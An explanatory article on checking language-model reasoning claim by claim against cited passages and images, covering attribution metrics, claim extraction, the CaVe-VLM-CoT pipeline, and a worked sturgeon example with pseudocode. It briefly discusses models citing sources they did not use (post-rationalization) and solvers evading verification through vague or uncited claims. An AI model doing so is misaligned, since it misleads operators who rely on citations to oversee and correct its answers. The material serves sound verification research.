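# Checking a model's reasoning claim by claim against retrieved evidence and images

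## What is being checked, and the parts of a checking system

Claim-by-claim verification checks text written by a language model. A second model or program compares each statement separately with the document or image that the first model gave as its source. The method suits systems that look things up before they answer, such as AI search engines and tools that answer questions about images. It is meant to find statements that the sources do not support, including those in an otherwise good answer.

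Most such systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which Lewis, Perez and colleagues named and tested in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). A retriever searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question, and a generator, which is a language model, writes the answer with those passages as input. Lewis and colleagues used Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of about 100 words. Anyone can read a retrieved passage and an operator can replace it, whereas the many facts a language model stores in its parameters, the numbers set by training, are hard to inspect or correct.

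Each retrieved passage is an evidence chunk. The system numbers the chunks, shows them to the model with the question, and instructs the model to mark each statement with the number of the chunk it is based on. This number is the citation index. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, can cite numbered images in the same way. Many models also write a reasoning trace, which is the set of intermediate steps they give before or with the answer. The model that writes the trace and the answer is the solver, and whatever checks the trace against the evidence is the verifier. A claim is one statement in the trace that the verifier can judge separately.

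Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of its search results, sometimes make claims that their cited sources don't support. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026. They split the resulting summaries into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each claim with the text of the pages its summary cited. Of these claims, 11.0% lacked support. No cited page addressed 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other on 1.4%.

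That figure is probably too high. The crawler skipped Facebook, YouTube and other social platforms, so a claim based on one of their pages could be counted as unsupported. If every claim that may have been miscounted this way were supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather and school-closure pages had also often changed by the time the crawler reached them.

Citations supported far fewer statements when the questions were harder. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 questions from a medical benchmark to Google in September 2026. They estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). The health topic alone cannot explain the difference, because Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of the claims in their small set of health summaries. But Xu and colleagues used trending searches,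 while the medical questions were long and often complex, and the two teams used different checkers. The rate of unsupported claims depends on the questions and the checker as well as the system being tested.

### A constructed example

In this invented example, a user supplies a photograph of a sturgeon, whose mouth is on the underside of its head, and asks what kind of feeding the mouth suits. The retriever returns ten chunks, Text 1 to Text 10. The solver correctly answers "bottom feeding", and its trace contains six claims.

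| Claim | Statement in the trace | Source cited | Content of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The image shows a mouth at the tip of the snout | Image 1 | A mouth on the underside |
| 2 | Sturgeon feed on the river bed | Text 2 | The same statement |
| 3 | They live only in fresh water | Text 4 | Many sturgeon move between sea and river |
| 4 | They can reach four metres | Text 7 | Their diet, with nothing on length |
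| 5 | They find food with their barbels (whisker-like feelers) | Text 12 | There is no Text 12 |
| 6 | So the mouth suits bottom feeding | None | |

Claim 2 is supported because the evidence, read fairly, establishes it. Claims 1 and 3 are contradicted: the photograph rules out claim 1, and Text 4 rules out claim 3. Claim 4 is unsupported because Text 7 neither establishes it nor rules it out. Claim 5 has an out-of-range citation because its index matches nothing that the solver received. Claim 6 is a conclusion from earlier steps. It is correct, but a mouth at the tip of the snout would be a poor reason to believe it.

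### Truth, support and the right answer

Claim 4 is true, since some sturgeon do grow longer than four metres. The verifier should still flag it, because a reader who opens Text 7 to confirm it will find nothing about length.

When people call a model's output accurate or well grounded, they may mean that its claims are true, that the cited evidence supports them, or that the final answer is right. A system can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

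*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple test for support. A source P supports a statement s if an ordinary hearer would agree that "According to P, s". By design, the test does not cover whether s is true, since that also depends on how good the source is, so a claim can pass the test and be false. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) describes a Wikipedia sentence that credited a film with several awards for its director's debut, while a table elsewhere in Wikipedia listed one. A model that repeated the sentence would be making a false claim that its source supports.

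Evidence can also fail to contradict a false claim. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) discuss the claim that the singer Shakira is Canadian. They advised their annotators not to mark it as refuted by a sentence describing her as Colombian, because the sentence does not rule out her holding both citizenships. Annotators who know that she is not Canadian have to leave that knowledge out of their judgment.

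A model's final answer can be right with little or no support behind it, so scoring only the answers can miss a lack of support. In one test set, the models of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions whose answers appeared in no retrieved document. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of having ChatGPT answer the same set of questions. In one, ChatGPT answered from memory and the best-matching passages were attached afterwards as citations. In the other, it read passages first. It recovered 38.3% of the expected short answers from memory and 40.4% after reading, but the cited passages fully supported only 26.7% of its statements from memory, compared with 73.6% after reading.

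Recent systems show the same separation between correct answers and supported reasoning. *CaVe-VLM-CoT* (Rao, Raza and Ramachandram, 2026) reports that its system answered 87.1% of 1,000 science questions correctly, while the retrieved text supported 40.8% of the factual sentences in its reasoning. The first figure is a percentage of questions and the second a percentage of sentences, so the difference between them is not the share of questions answered correctly by luck. Agnoli and colleagues found no correlation between how well the cited pages supported a health summary and how the summary scored for accuracy and completeness on criteria written by physicians.

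The two measures can move in opposite directions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports on an analysis of 4,326 Google searches that the start-up Oumi did for the New York Times. Between two generations of Google's model, the share of correct summaries rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of those correct summaries that Oumi could not verify from the linked pages also rose, from 37% to 56%. Google says the study has serious holes.

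A verifier that compares claims with cited evidence measures how well the evidence supports them. If the sources are reliable, this support is also some evidence that the claims are true. It does not show whether the solver used the passage it cites, since a model can write from memory and attach a suitable source afterwards. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) discuss this in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*.

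### One verdict for the response, or one for each claim

A verifier can also give the whole response a single verdict, which takes less computation. If it passes the sturgeon trace because the answer is right, it overlooks four bad claims. If it fails the trace, it rejects claim 2 along with the rest, without showing what needs repair.

Judging sentence by sentence is better but still coarse. Min and colleagues had ChatGPT write short biographies and found that a sentence contained 4.4 separate claims on average. In 40% of the sentences, some claims had support and others had none. A rule that demands complete support can also give very different texts the same score. In one of their examples, the source supports 66.7% of the claims in one biography and 10.0% in another, but both score zero.

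The Google data show the same pattern on a larger scale. In the median summary that Xu and colleagues checked, the cited pages supported 93.3% of the claims, but only 41.9% of summaries had every claim supported. An all-or-nothing check would reject the other 58%.

Counting claims has its own weaknesses. The usual score weights every claim equally, although claim 1 in the sturgeon trace bears directly on the answer and claim 4 is irrelevant to it. The score also ignores what the response leaves out, so a model can improve its score by writing less. Dividing the text into claims before checking can also introduce errors.

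### From FEVER to ALCE

The labels come from fact-checking research. FEVER, the data set that Thorne and colleagues published in 2018, contains 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote the claims by extracting facts from Wikipedia and altering many of them, for instance by negating a statement or swapping one name for another. In a separate stage, annotators marked each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info". For supported and refuted claims, they also recorded the sentences that justified the label.

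Earlier work on entailment, the question of whether one text implies another, gave programs both the claim and the passage. FEVER required programs to find the passage themselves. The best early program labeled 50.9% of claims correctly, and 31.9% when it also had to produce the right evidence. FEVER's lasting contributions are the third label, which separates a lack of evidence in the sources from contradiction, and the rule that a verdict must come with its evidence.

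Text from a model is seldom as self-contained as FEVER's claims, which were short sentences meant to stand alone. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of the reply "he was 25 years old" from a conversation about George Harrison. To check it, a reader must first work out that "he" is Harrison and that the reply gives his age when his first solo album was released. Their framework, "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), applies the "according to" test to the full meaning of a sentence in its context. It extended evidence-based checking from isolated claims to the dialogue, summaries and descriptions that models produce.

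AIS relied on human judges. In 2023 Gao and colleagues automated much of the work in ALCE, a benchmark for answers with numbered citations. They used an entailment model, a classifier that decides whether one text implies another. Write φ(P, s) = 1 when the model finds that passage P entails statement s, and 0 otherwise. ALCE then defines two scores:

- Citation recall is 1 for a statement if it has at least one citation and φ(all its cited passages joined together, s) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
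- Citation precision is 1 for a single citation if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage alone does not entail the statement and the remaining cited passages still do.

Suppose a statement cites Texts 2, 4 and 5, and the three together entail it. If Text 2 does not entail the statement alone, and Texts 4 and 5 entail it without Text 2, the citation of Text 2 is irrelevant. Recall for the statement is 1, and if the other two citations are relevant, the average precision is two thirds. ALCE scores the correctness of the answer separately, which exposed the well-informed but badly sourced answers from memory.

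FActScore appeared in the same year and supplied the smaller unit. Min and colleagues break a text into atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and report the share that a chosen source supports:

FActScore of a response = (number of atomic facts that the source supports) ÷ (number of atomic facts in the response)

Checked against Wikipedia, ChatGPT's biographies scored 58.3%. Biographies from Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5%, so access to documents had not removed the problem. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) reports that researchers have since proposed using general language models instead of entailment models to judge support, and have applied citation recall and precision to individual atomic claims.

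The same score name can mean different things in different papers. Rao and colleagues, for example, calculate citation recall as the number of citations divided by the number of factual sentences, capped at 1, so a trace could score 1 even if every citation in it were wrong.

### The CaVe-VLM-CoT pipeline

CaVe-VLM-CoT, which Rao and colleagues published in June 2026, combines these ideas in a system for multiple-choice questions, with or without images. Its five modules run in sequence, with a loop from the last back to the first.

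The Extractor, a fairly small language model, turns the question into search queries. It receives the question, the answer options, and a machine-made caption of any image, along with any text found in the image. A fixed rule then adds one query for each option so that the search covers all of them. One example query is "sturgeon bottom feeding mouth adaptation".

The Retriever runs the queries against a local library of science lectures and against the web. In the library it combines a keyword search with a search by similarity of meaning, and another model ranks the pooled results. The Solver receives at most five chunks per query and ten in all, the number in the sturgeon example. Rao and colleagues also tried retrieving regions of images, but got worse results than with text alone, so they now pass the question's images straight to the Solver.

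The Solver is a vision-language model that writes its trace in fixed blocks: observations about the image if there is one, a summary of the problem, the reasoning and the conclusion. Each reasoning step must open with "According to" and a numbered text, or with "From domain knowledge". Observations must cite a numbered image. The instructions state that no citation is better than one that does not support the claim.

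The Citation Injector finds claims that still lack a citation, scores how well each one matches the retrieved chunks, and adds a citation when the score exceeds 0.4. The scoring model also ranks the search results, so a high score mainly indicates that a claim and a chunk are about the same thing, not that the chunk supports the claim. In the sturgeon trace, the Injector might well attach Text 2 to claim 6. An added citation gives the Verifier something to test, but it isn't evidence of what the Solver relied on.

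The Verifier, the largest model of the five modules, receives the trace, the chunks and the original images. It makes three checks:

- whether the cited chunk supports the stated fact
- whether every citation index is in range
- whether any description of an image contradicts the image

In the sturgeon trace, the support check should pass claim 2 and stop claims 3 and 4. The range check should stop claim 5, and the image check should stop claim 1. The Verifier then returns a verdict in a fixed format. In testing, its accept-or-reject decisions matched a reference label just over half the time. When the Verifier reports a serious error, the Extractor receives a note of what failed and searches again, for up to three attempts in total.

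Even if the Injector gives claim 6 a citation, none of the three checks tests whether it follows from claims 1 and 2.

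## Dividing the reasoning into claims and deciding what each is checked against

The sturgeon trace was already divided into six short claims. Real traces run several statements together, use pronouns and mix facts with opinions, so a checking system has to produce the list of claims itself. It also has to decide what to compare each claim with. For example, a cited passage can settle claim 3, but the system has to compare claim 6 with the earlier claims to see whether it follows from them.

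The alternative to checking each claim is to read the whole trace and judge whether it is convincing. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, showed 19 undergraduates a model's answers to competition-style mathematics problems and asked whether each answer was right. The students judged 83.6% of cases correctly from the answer alone and 80.9% when they could also read the model's reasoning. With only 40 problems, the drop may be due to chance, but the reasoning gave these students little help.

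Language models acting as judges also had trouble with fluent reasoning. Zhu and colleagues looked at wrong grade-school mathematics answers that the judges had accepted before seeing any reasoning. When shown the reasoning of one small model from early in its training, the judges caught 71.7% of these errors. After the model went through preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, they caught 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training made the faulty reasoning more convincing.

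### From sentences to claims

Suppose another trace describes a photograph of a young beluga, a kind of sturgeon. The solver then writes, "This magnificent fish feeds on the river bed when young and later hunts other fish, so its diet changes with age (Text 3)." Text 3 states that young beluga sturgeon feed on the river bed but does not mention adults.

The system first selects content that can be checked. It drops the word "magnificent" from the sentence about the fish, because that is a matter of taste, and keeps the rest. It would drop a sentence such as "Let us compare the options" entirely. Sentences with no factual claim are common. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) had annotators label sentences from 396 Microsoft Copilot answers, and only 63% of the sentences in the final sample contained a factual claim.

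Splitting the remaining text gives three statements:

- This fish feeds on the river bed when young.
- This fish later hunts other fish.
- Its diet changes with age.

The words "when young" have to stay in the first statement. Without them, a passage about adults hunting in open water might seem to contradict it.

The system then restores the missing context. "This fish", "its" and "later" mean little outside the original sentence, and "the beluga" would be a poor replacement because a white whale has the same name. The finished claims are:

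- The beluga sturgeon feeds on the river bed when young.
- The beluga sturgeon hunts other fish as an adult.
- The beluga sturgeon's diet changes with age.

Text 3 supports the claim about young fish but not the claim about adults. The claim about changing diet is inferred from the other two, so half of its basis is unsupported. A verifier given the original sentence whole might have passed it, since Text 3 supports part of it.

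Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction method, restores some of the context before splitting sentences into claims. A language model selects the checkable content, then looks for unclear references and grammar that allows two readings. If the surrounding text settles the meaning, the model rewrites the sentence and splits it. If readers would probably disagree about the meaning, Claimify leaves out the whole sentence, including any clear parts. That is reasonable for fact-checking, where the aim is to avoid misreading people. A verifier of reasoning traces should list such a sentence as unchecked, because otherwise a solver could escape checking by writing vaguely.

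A claim can also include too much context. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) ask for claims that can stand alone with as little information as possible. The evidence must support every detail that is added. If the system wrote "the beluga, the largest sturgeon, feeds on the river bed when young", Text 3 would no longer fully support the claim, although the solver's sentence contained nothing about size.

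There is no obvious point at which to stop splitting a claim. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example that California and New York banned plastic bags. This divides naturally into one claim for each state, but it could be split further, into claims such as "California exists". A practical rule is to stop when the parts would probably receive the same verdict.

### How accurately models extract claims

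Language models rarely distort the text when they split it into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) manually checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. They judged 409 of them (99.8%) faithful, meaning that the claim matched what the response said, whether or not that was true. Thirteen of the 410 (3.2%) were correct but could not be understood on their own, and the model missed three claims.

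The sample was small, and two of the authors did the checking. The responses were biographies and collections of facts about subjects such as chemical elements and mountains. Reasoning traces contain more conclusions and references to earlier steps, so they are probably harder to divide.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared four extraction methods on the Copilot answers. GPT-4o extracted and scored the claims for every method, and the researchers checked samples of its scoring by hand.

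| Method | Claims that follow from the original text | Checkable information that the claims cover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |

VeriScore's claims were almost always faithful, but they covered little more than half of the checkable information. A verifier cannot flag a statement that never becomes a claim. Even Claimify, the researchers' own method, missed about an eighth of the information.

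The 3.2% figure may also understate the problems caused by missing context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "John Smith supports government regulations". It reads as a complete claim, but the original sentence was about views he expressed in a podcast on electric vehicles. A search might find that he opposes regulation in another field, and the verifier might then reject the claim.

To measure this problem, they had a model write a longer version of each claim with as much context as possible. They then searched for evidence for each version separately and compared the verdicts. With Google as the search engine, the verdicts differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims. For another 7.9%, both versions passed, but the evidence for the original did not support the longer version. The risk should be lower when a verifier reads only the chunk that the solver cited, because there is no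 new search that could return evidence about the wrong subject.

Separate claims seem easier to judge than whole sentences. Bouchard and colleagues had two models grade the same material and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.78 to 0.84 for claims and 0.63 to 0.70 for sentences. A partly true sentence leaves more room for disagreement, though two graders can agree and both be wrong. The responses in the study contained about five claims per sentence, so a verifier that makes one call per claim would need about five times as many calls as one that makes one call per sentence.

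### When splitting improves the verdict

The main argument for splitting is that verifiers often accept a compound statement when the evidence supports only part of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring error in cases where the splitting step left a complex statement whole. The Verifier in CaVe-VLM-CoT could make the same error because Rao and colleagues instruct it not to report partial support as an error, to prevent excessive flagging. Under those instructions, it could accept the original beluga sentence.

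A system that needs one verdict for the original sentence has to combine the verdicts on its parts. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives a strict rule in which one contradicted part makes the whole sentence contradicted and, if no part is contradicted, one unsupported part makes the whole unsupported. Elsewhere, the paper also describes a majority vote, which would bring back the original problem because two supported parts could outvote a contradicted one. A verifier of reasoning traces can avoid choosing between these rules by reporting each claim separately.

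Earlier studies found that splitting claims had inconsistent effects on the accuracy of the final verdicts, according to *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025). *MiniCheck* (2024) tested splitting by dividing claims into two to four facts and requiring the document to support every one. GPT-4's performance hardly changed, and the results for smaller specialized checkers were mixed. Since splitting multiplied the cost by two to four, the paper advises against it until it clearly improves accuracy.

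Studies of numerical claims disagree on whether splitting helps. In *QuanTemp* (2024), splitting improved macro F1 by 31.6%. This score balances missed cases against wrongly assigned ones and gives every label equal weight. But *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no questions made the verdicts worse. Some of the questions were about side issues and distracted the model from the fact being checked. The model also made several attempts at each claim, which already covered the claim's different aspects. Splitting may therefore help most when the verifier would not otherwise examine the parts.

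The evidence given with each part also matters. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts. Annotators then marked the sentences in news articles that were relevant to each part. Splitting significantly improved the verdicts when the verifier received each part with its own evidence. When it received all the evidence for the whole claim with every part, splitting brought no improvement and often made the verdicts worse, both on the rumours and on two other fact-checking data sets. The improvement from giving each part its own evidence is close to a best case, because people selected that evidence by hand.

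Akhter and colleagues also tested how errors in the verdicts on the parts affect the final verdict. A verifier that labeled uncertain cases "unverified" harmed the final verdict less than one that gave them wrong verdicts.

In a cited trace, the solver has already partly matched its claims to evidence. But a single citation at the end of a long sentence does not show which part of the sentence it supports. Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues (2026) address this in *Wyvern*, a system that writes illustrated reports, by checking each claim against all the references in its paragraph. This avoids flagging a supported claim just because its citation appears elsewhere in the paragraph. However, it also misses citations attached to the wrong statement, because a claim passes if any reference in the paragraph supports it.

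To save work, Wyvern compares claims with summaries of the references and opens the full text only when a summary seems not to support a claim. Checking the full text can clear a claim that looked doubtful because the summary was short, but this step misses claims that passed because the summary was wrong.

*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) argues that a fixed splitting rule can handle dense and simple sentences badly, and proposes adjusting the amount of splitting to the text. Together, these studies favour separating statements that may get different verdicts and keeping each one with its own evidence, but they give little reason to split further.

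### What each claim is checked against

A claim's wording often indicates what should support it. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024), Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues introduced REVEAL, a data set for testing verifiers of step-by-step answers. REVEAL separates attribution steps, which state facts that a source should support, from logical steps, which draw a conclusion from earlier steps. A step can be both. The verifier compares an attribution step with evidence passages and checks whether a logical step's conclusion follows from the earlier steps. The verifiers they tested had particular trouble judging logical correctness and detecting contradictions.

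REVEAL covers answers to text questions. A trace about a photograph also needs a check against the image, and traces sometimes include general knowledge for which the solver has no source.

| Type of claim | Example | What the verifier compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Fact from a text | "They live only in fresh water" (claim 3) | The cited chunk |
| Observation | "The image shows a mouth at the tip of the snout" (claim 1) | The photograph |
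| Conclusion | "So the mouth suits bottom feeding" (claim 6) | The earlier claims on which it depends |
| General knowledge | "Fish breathe through gills", with no source | Nothing supplied, unless the system searches for evidence |

Sentences should be split into claims before the claims are sorted by type, because one sentence can contain several types. "The mouth is on the underside, which is typical of fish that feed on the bottom" combines an observation with a fact about other fish. The photograph can confirm only the observation. Statements about images may also need splitting, for instance into what is present and where it is.

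Connecting words don't reliably show whether a sentence only draws a conclusion. "Therefore the sturgeon, which has no teeth, sucks up its food" begins like a conclusion but also introduces a new fact, that the sturgeon has no teeth. If the verifier treats the whole sentence as a conclusion, it may never look for evidence of that fact.

### Conclusions from earlier claims

Claim 6 is that the sturgeon's mouth suits bottom feeding. It depends on claim 1, that the mouth is at the tip of the snout, and claim 2, that sturgeon feed on the river bed. The verifier has to check whether claims 1 and 2 are true and whether claim 6 follows from them.

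Claim 2 holds, but the photograph contradicts claim 1. The inference is also weak, because claim 1, if true, would count against the conclusion, leaving only claim 2 to support it. The solver's argument therefore doesn't support claim 6, even though claim 6 is the right answer.

The solver can repair the reasoning by replacing claim 1 with what the photograph shows, a mouth on the underside. The corrected observation and claim 2 together then give good reason to accept claim 6. The errors in claims 3, 4 and 5 do not affect this because claim 6 does not depend on them. To work this out, the verifier needs a record of which claims each conclusion uses.

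Longer chains of reasoning are more likely to contain an error. If a conclusion needs five earlier claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all five are right only 77% of the time.

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a verifier that records these dependencies. A language model first lists the facts, assumptions and constraints in the question without seeing the trace, because seeing it might lead the model to leave out a constraint that the reasoning had broken. Another call to the model then rewrites the trace as a series of small steps. Each step names its premises, which can only be facts given in the question, assumptions or earlier claims.

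A program checks that no step relies on a later one, repeats the calculations, and tests any constraints that the model could write as formulas. For inferences in ordinary language, a model receives the premises, the rule of inference and the claim, and judges whether the claim follows. VeryTrace's short list of rules includes a general one for reasoning that fits none of the others.

When the model checks the final conclusion, it assumes that all the earlier claims are valid. This keeps the question narrow, but the conclusion can pass even if an earlier claim is false. VeryTrace therefore accepts a trace only if every other check has passed too. When a check fails, the solver receives the location and nature of the error and tries again.

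Zhong and colleagues tested the verifier separately on the grade-school mathematics part of ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people have marked the errors. The verifier accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. They describe the test as small-scale.

Those rates may not carry over to claims like the one about the sturgeon's mouth, because VeryTrace benefits from calculations that a program can repeat. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the program handled 80.7% of the checks on calculation steps. On puzzles about family relationships in short stories, it handled 2.8%, and a language model had to judge the rest. With the strongest solver, VeryTrace reached 70.0% accuracy on these puzzles, compared with 70.3% for a simpler method in which the model writes questions to check its own draft.

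VeryTrace also assumes the facts in a question are true. This works for a math problem that gives the amount of money someone has. But in the sturgeon trace, the starting facts are the solver's own readings of a photograph and several passages, and it misread both the photograph and Text 4. A verifier for such traces should check the observations and cited facts before it tests the conclusions.

### Claims without a citation

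CaVe-VLM-CoT lets its Solver write "From domain knowledge" before a reasoning step that has no retrieved source, but only after the Solver has considered all the retrieved evidence. The label discourages invented citations and shows the reader which steps don't come from the retrieved documents. But it can also let false statements bypass the Verifier, which checks whether cited chunks support the claims that cite them. A statement with the domain-knowledge label cites no chunk, so the Verifier has nothing to check it against.

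Uncited statements were common. On the 1,000 science questions, the ratio of citations to factual sentences averaged 0.241, or roughly one citation for every four sentences, even with the Citation Injector running. Many factual sentences therefore never reached the check for textual support. The Verifier is also instructed not to report inferences from common knowledge as errors.

A verifier should mark these claims as unchecked, separately from the supported ones. Searching for evidence on all of them would use a lot of resources and often confirm facts nobody doubts, such as that fish have gills. It makes more sense to search only when the final answer depends on the claim.

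The Citation Injector tries to fill these gaps by attaching a retrieved chunk when its matching score passes 0.4. It skips observations, which get image citations from a separate procedure based on patterns in the text. It uses the same chunk numbers the Solver saw. If the numbering shifted, a good citation would point to the wrong passage and the Verifier would report an error the Solver had not made.

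Since the score measures relevance and not support, a passage saying that sturgeon rarely reach four metres could score highly for a claim that they usually do. An entailment model would work better here because it would separate supporting passages from contradicting ones. Conclusions such as claim 6 need a link to the claims they depend on, and should not receive a text citation by this method.

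It is hard to tell how much the Injector helps. Rao and colleagues report that citation precision rose from 0.249 with retrieval alone to 0.543 with the full system, but the full system also added the Verifier and repeated searches. Their precision score also gives half a mark to a citation whose chunk neither supports nor contradicts the claim, so the Injector could gain marks by attaching passages that are only on the same subject.

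### When the cited source supports the claim but did not produce it

Suppose the Solver writes from memory that sturgeon feed on the river bed, and the Injector then attaches a citation to Text 2. The citation is correct because Text 2 contains the same claim, but the Solver would have written the same sentence even if the retriever had never found Text 2.

A claim can be supported by evidence that the model did not use to produce it. In one version of their tests of CaVe-VLM-CoT, Rao and colleagues gave the Solver the question and any images but no retrieved text. Their measure still counted 12.5% of the Solver's factual sentences as supported by evidence.

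A model that writes its own citations can state what it already believed and then cite a document that matches. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model actually relied on the document. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. That figure is a maximum rather than a general rate, but it shows that a citation in the solver's own text is weak evidence of what the solver used.

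Comparing a claim with its source cannot show whether the solver used the source or its memory, because the claim reads the same either way. To find out, an operator has to change the evidence and run the solver again. If Text 2 now says that sturgeon feed near the surface and the solver still writes that they feed on the river bed, it is not following Text 2 on this point. Removing the passage is a weaker test. The solver may repeat the claim because another chunk contains the same fact, or because it falls back on memory when the passage is missing, even if it used the passage the first time.

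A correct citation is enough for a reader who only wants to confirm that sturgeon feed on the river bed. Faithfulness matters more to an operator who expects to control the answers by updating the documents. If a hospital replaces an old dosage guideline and the solver has been writing the dose from memory, the answers may stay the same. Nobody could have predicted this from the earlier citations, which looked correct under the old guideline. A system that adds citations afterwards should at least record which ones came from the solver and which from the injector, so that nobody mistakes an added citation for a record of how the answer was produced.

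## Checking that each citation points to evidence that exists

Claim 5 of the sturgeon trace cites Text 12, but the solver received only ten texts. The verifier has nothing to compare the claim with, so it should check that the cited text exists before judging whether it supports the claim. A program can run this simple test without interpreting the claim.

### The range test

The program first parses the citation in the trace into a type (text or image) and an index. It then checks whether the index is between 1 and the number of items of that type that the solver received.

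```
check_citation(citation, texts, images):
    type, index = parse(citation)
    if parsing fails:          return "unreadable"
    if type is "text":         limit = count(texts)
    if type is "image":        limit = count(images)
    if 1 <= index <= limit:    return "in range"
    otherwise:                 return "out of range"
```

For claim 5, the parser returns the type "text" and the index 12. The limit is 10, so the program reports that the citation is out of range. The citations in claims 1 to 4 all pass, although three of those claims are bad. Claim 6 has no citation to test.

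The program has to use separate index limits for texts and images. The sturgeon question came with ten texts and one photograph. If the program compared every index with the total of eleven, it would accept a citation of Image 2 even though there is no second image.

Parsing citations is harder than checking that their evidence exists, because models write citations in many ways. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule-based parser for research reports that recognises numbered references, footnotes and web links. It also expands ranges, so it would turn "Texts 9 to 12" into four citations, two of them out of range. If a parser silently skips a format it does not recognise, the claim looks uncited, so the pseudocode has a separate result for unreadable citations.

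The program also needs to know where the numbering starts. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a citation feature in its Claude models, numbers documents from 0 and pages from 1. Ten documents would therefore have indices 0 to 9, so the pseudocode above would reject the first document and accept index 10, which does not exist.

In CaVe-VLM-CoT, the Verifier model uses a single call to check whether the cited evidence exists, judge whether it supports the claim, and examine the image. It can label a problem a "fake citation" and note that the evidence doesn't exist. Rao and colleagues do not report how often it gets this right. Ordinary code could check that the evidence exists using very little compute, and it would give the same answer every time. In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) timed a program that makes similar checks and found that it typically handled 14 claims in about nine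 millionths of a second.

However, a strong model may be just as accurate as code. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) present Sauron, a system that checks the work of AI agents, in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*. When they replaced its mechanical comparisons with calls to GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy did not change and the cost rose by only 1%. Few claims in that test were simple enough for a mechanical comparison, so it could not have shown a large effect. The main reason to use code is that it is predictable. A model is still useful for a citation such as "the second passage", which it can convert into an index for the code to check.

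### When the Solver and Verifier number the chunks differently

The range test works only if "Text 4" refers to the same chunk for the Solver and the Verifier. In CaVe-VLM-CoT, the Verifier rebuilds the numbered list from the retrieved results, so it has to filter them exactly as the Solver's prompt did and apply the same limits of five chunks per query and ten in total. As with the Citation Injector, a difference of one entry would make the Verifier reject valid citations, which Rao and colleagues warn sets off needless retries.

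The limits discard a lot of material, so the lists can differ considerably. The Extractor wrote an average of 7.5 queries per science question. At five chunks per query, these could supply about 37 chunks for ten places.

Suppose the Solver's filter keeps Text 1, but the Verifier's filter drops it because it is short. Every later chunk moves up one place in the Verifier's list, which now ends at Text 9. The contents of Texts 3, 5 and 8 below are additions to the sturgeon example.

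| Citation | What the Solver read | What the Verifier opens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 2 (claim 2) | Sturgeon feed on the river bed | The old Text 3, on spawning | The Verifier flags a supported claim |
| Text 4 (claim 3) | Many sturgeon move between sea and river | The old Text 5, on eggs | A contradicted claim looks merely unsupported |
| Text 7 (claim 4) | Their diet, with nothing on length | The old Text 8, on record lengths | An unsupported claim passes |
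| Text 10 (not cited in the trace) | The last chunk | Nothing | The range test reports an error |

All ten indices now point to the wrong place, but the range test catches only Text 10. The sturgeon trace never cites Text 10, so the test would find no new errors in it. If the Verifier filled the empty place with an eleventh chunk from the search results, even a citation of Text 10 would pass.

A shifted index can make the Verifier reject correct citations, as Rao and colleagues mention, but claim 4 shows that it can also make a bad citation look correct.

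The safest remedy is to build the list once and give the same copy to both models. Another remedy is to give each chunk an identifier that stays the same when its position changes. If a system must build the list twice, it can compute a digest of each list, a short code that changes if the contents do, and compare the two digests before checking any claims. Gupta's program stores a digest of its evidence.

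### Image-citation precision

Rao and colleagues also turn the range test into a score for each answer:

Image-citation precision = (image citations with an index from 1 to the number of images) ÷ (all image citations in the answer)

The sturgeon trace has one photograph and one image citation, Image 1 in claim 1. Its precision is 1 ÷ 1 = 1, a perfect score, even though the photograph contradicts the claim, because the formula tests only whether the index is valid.

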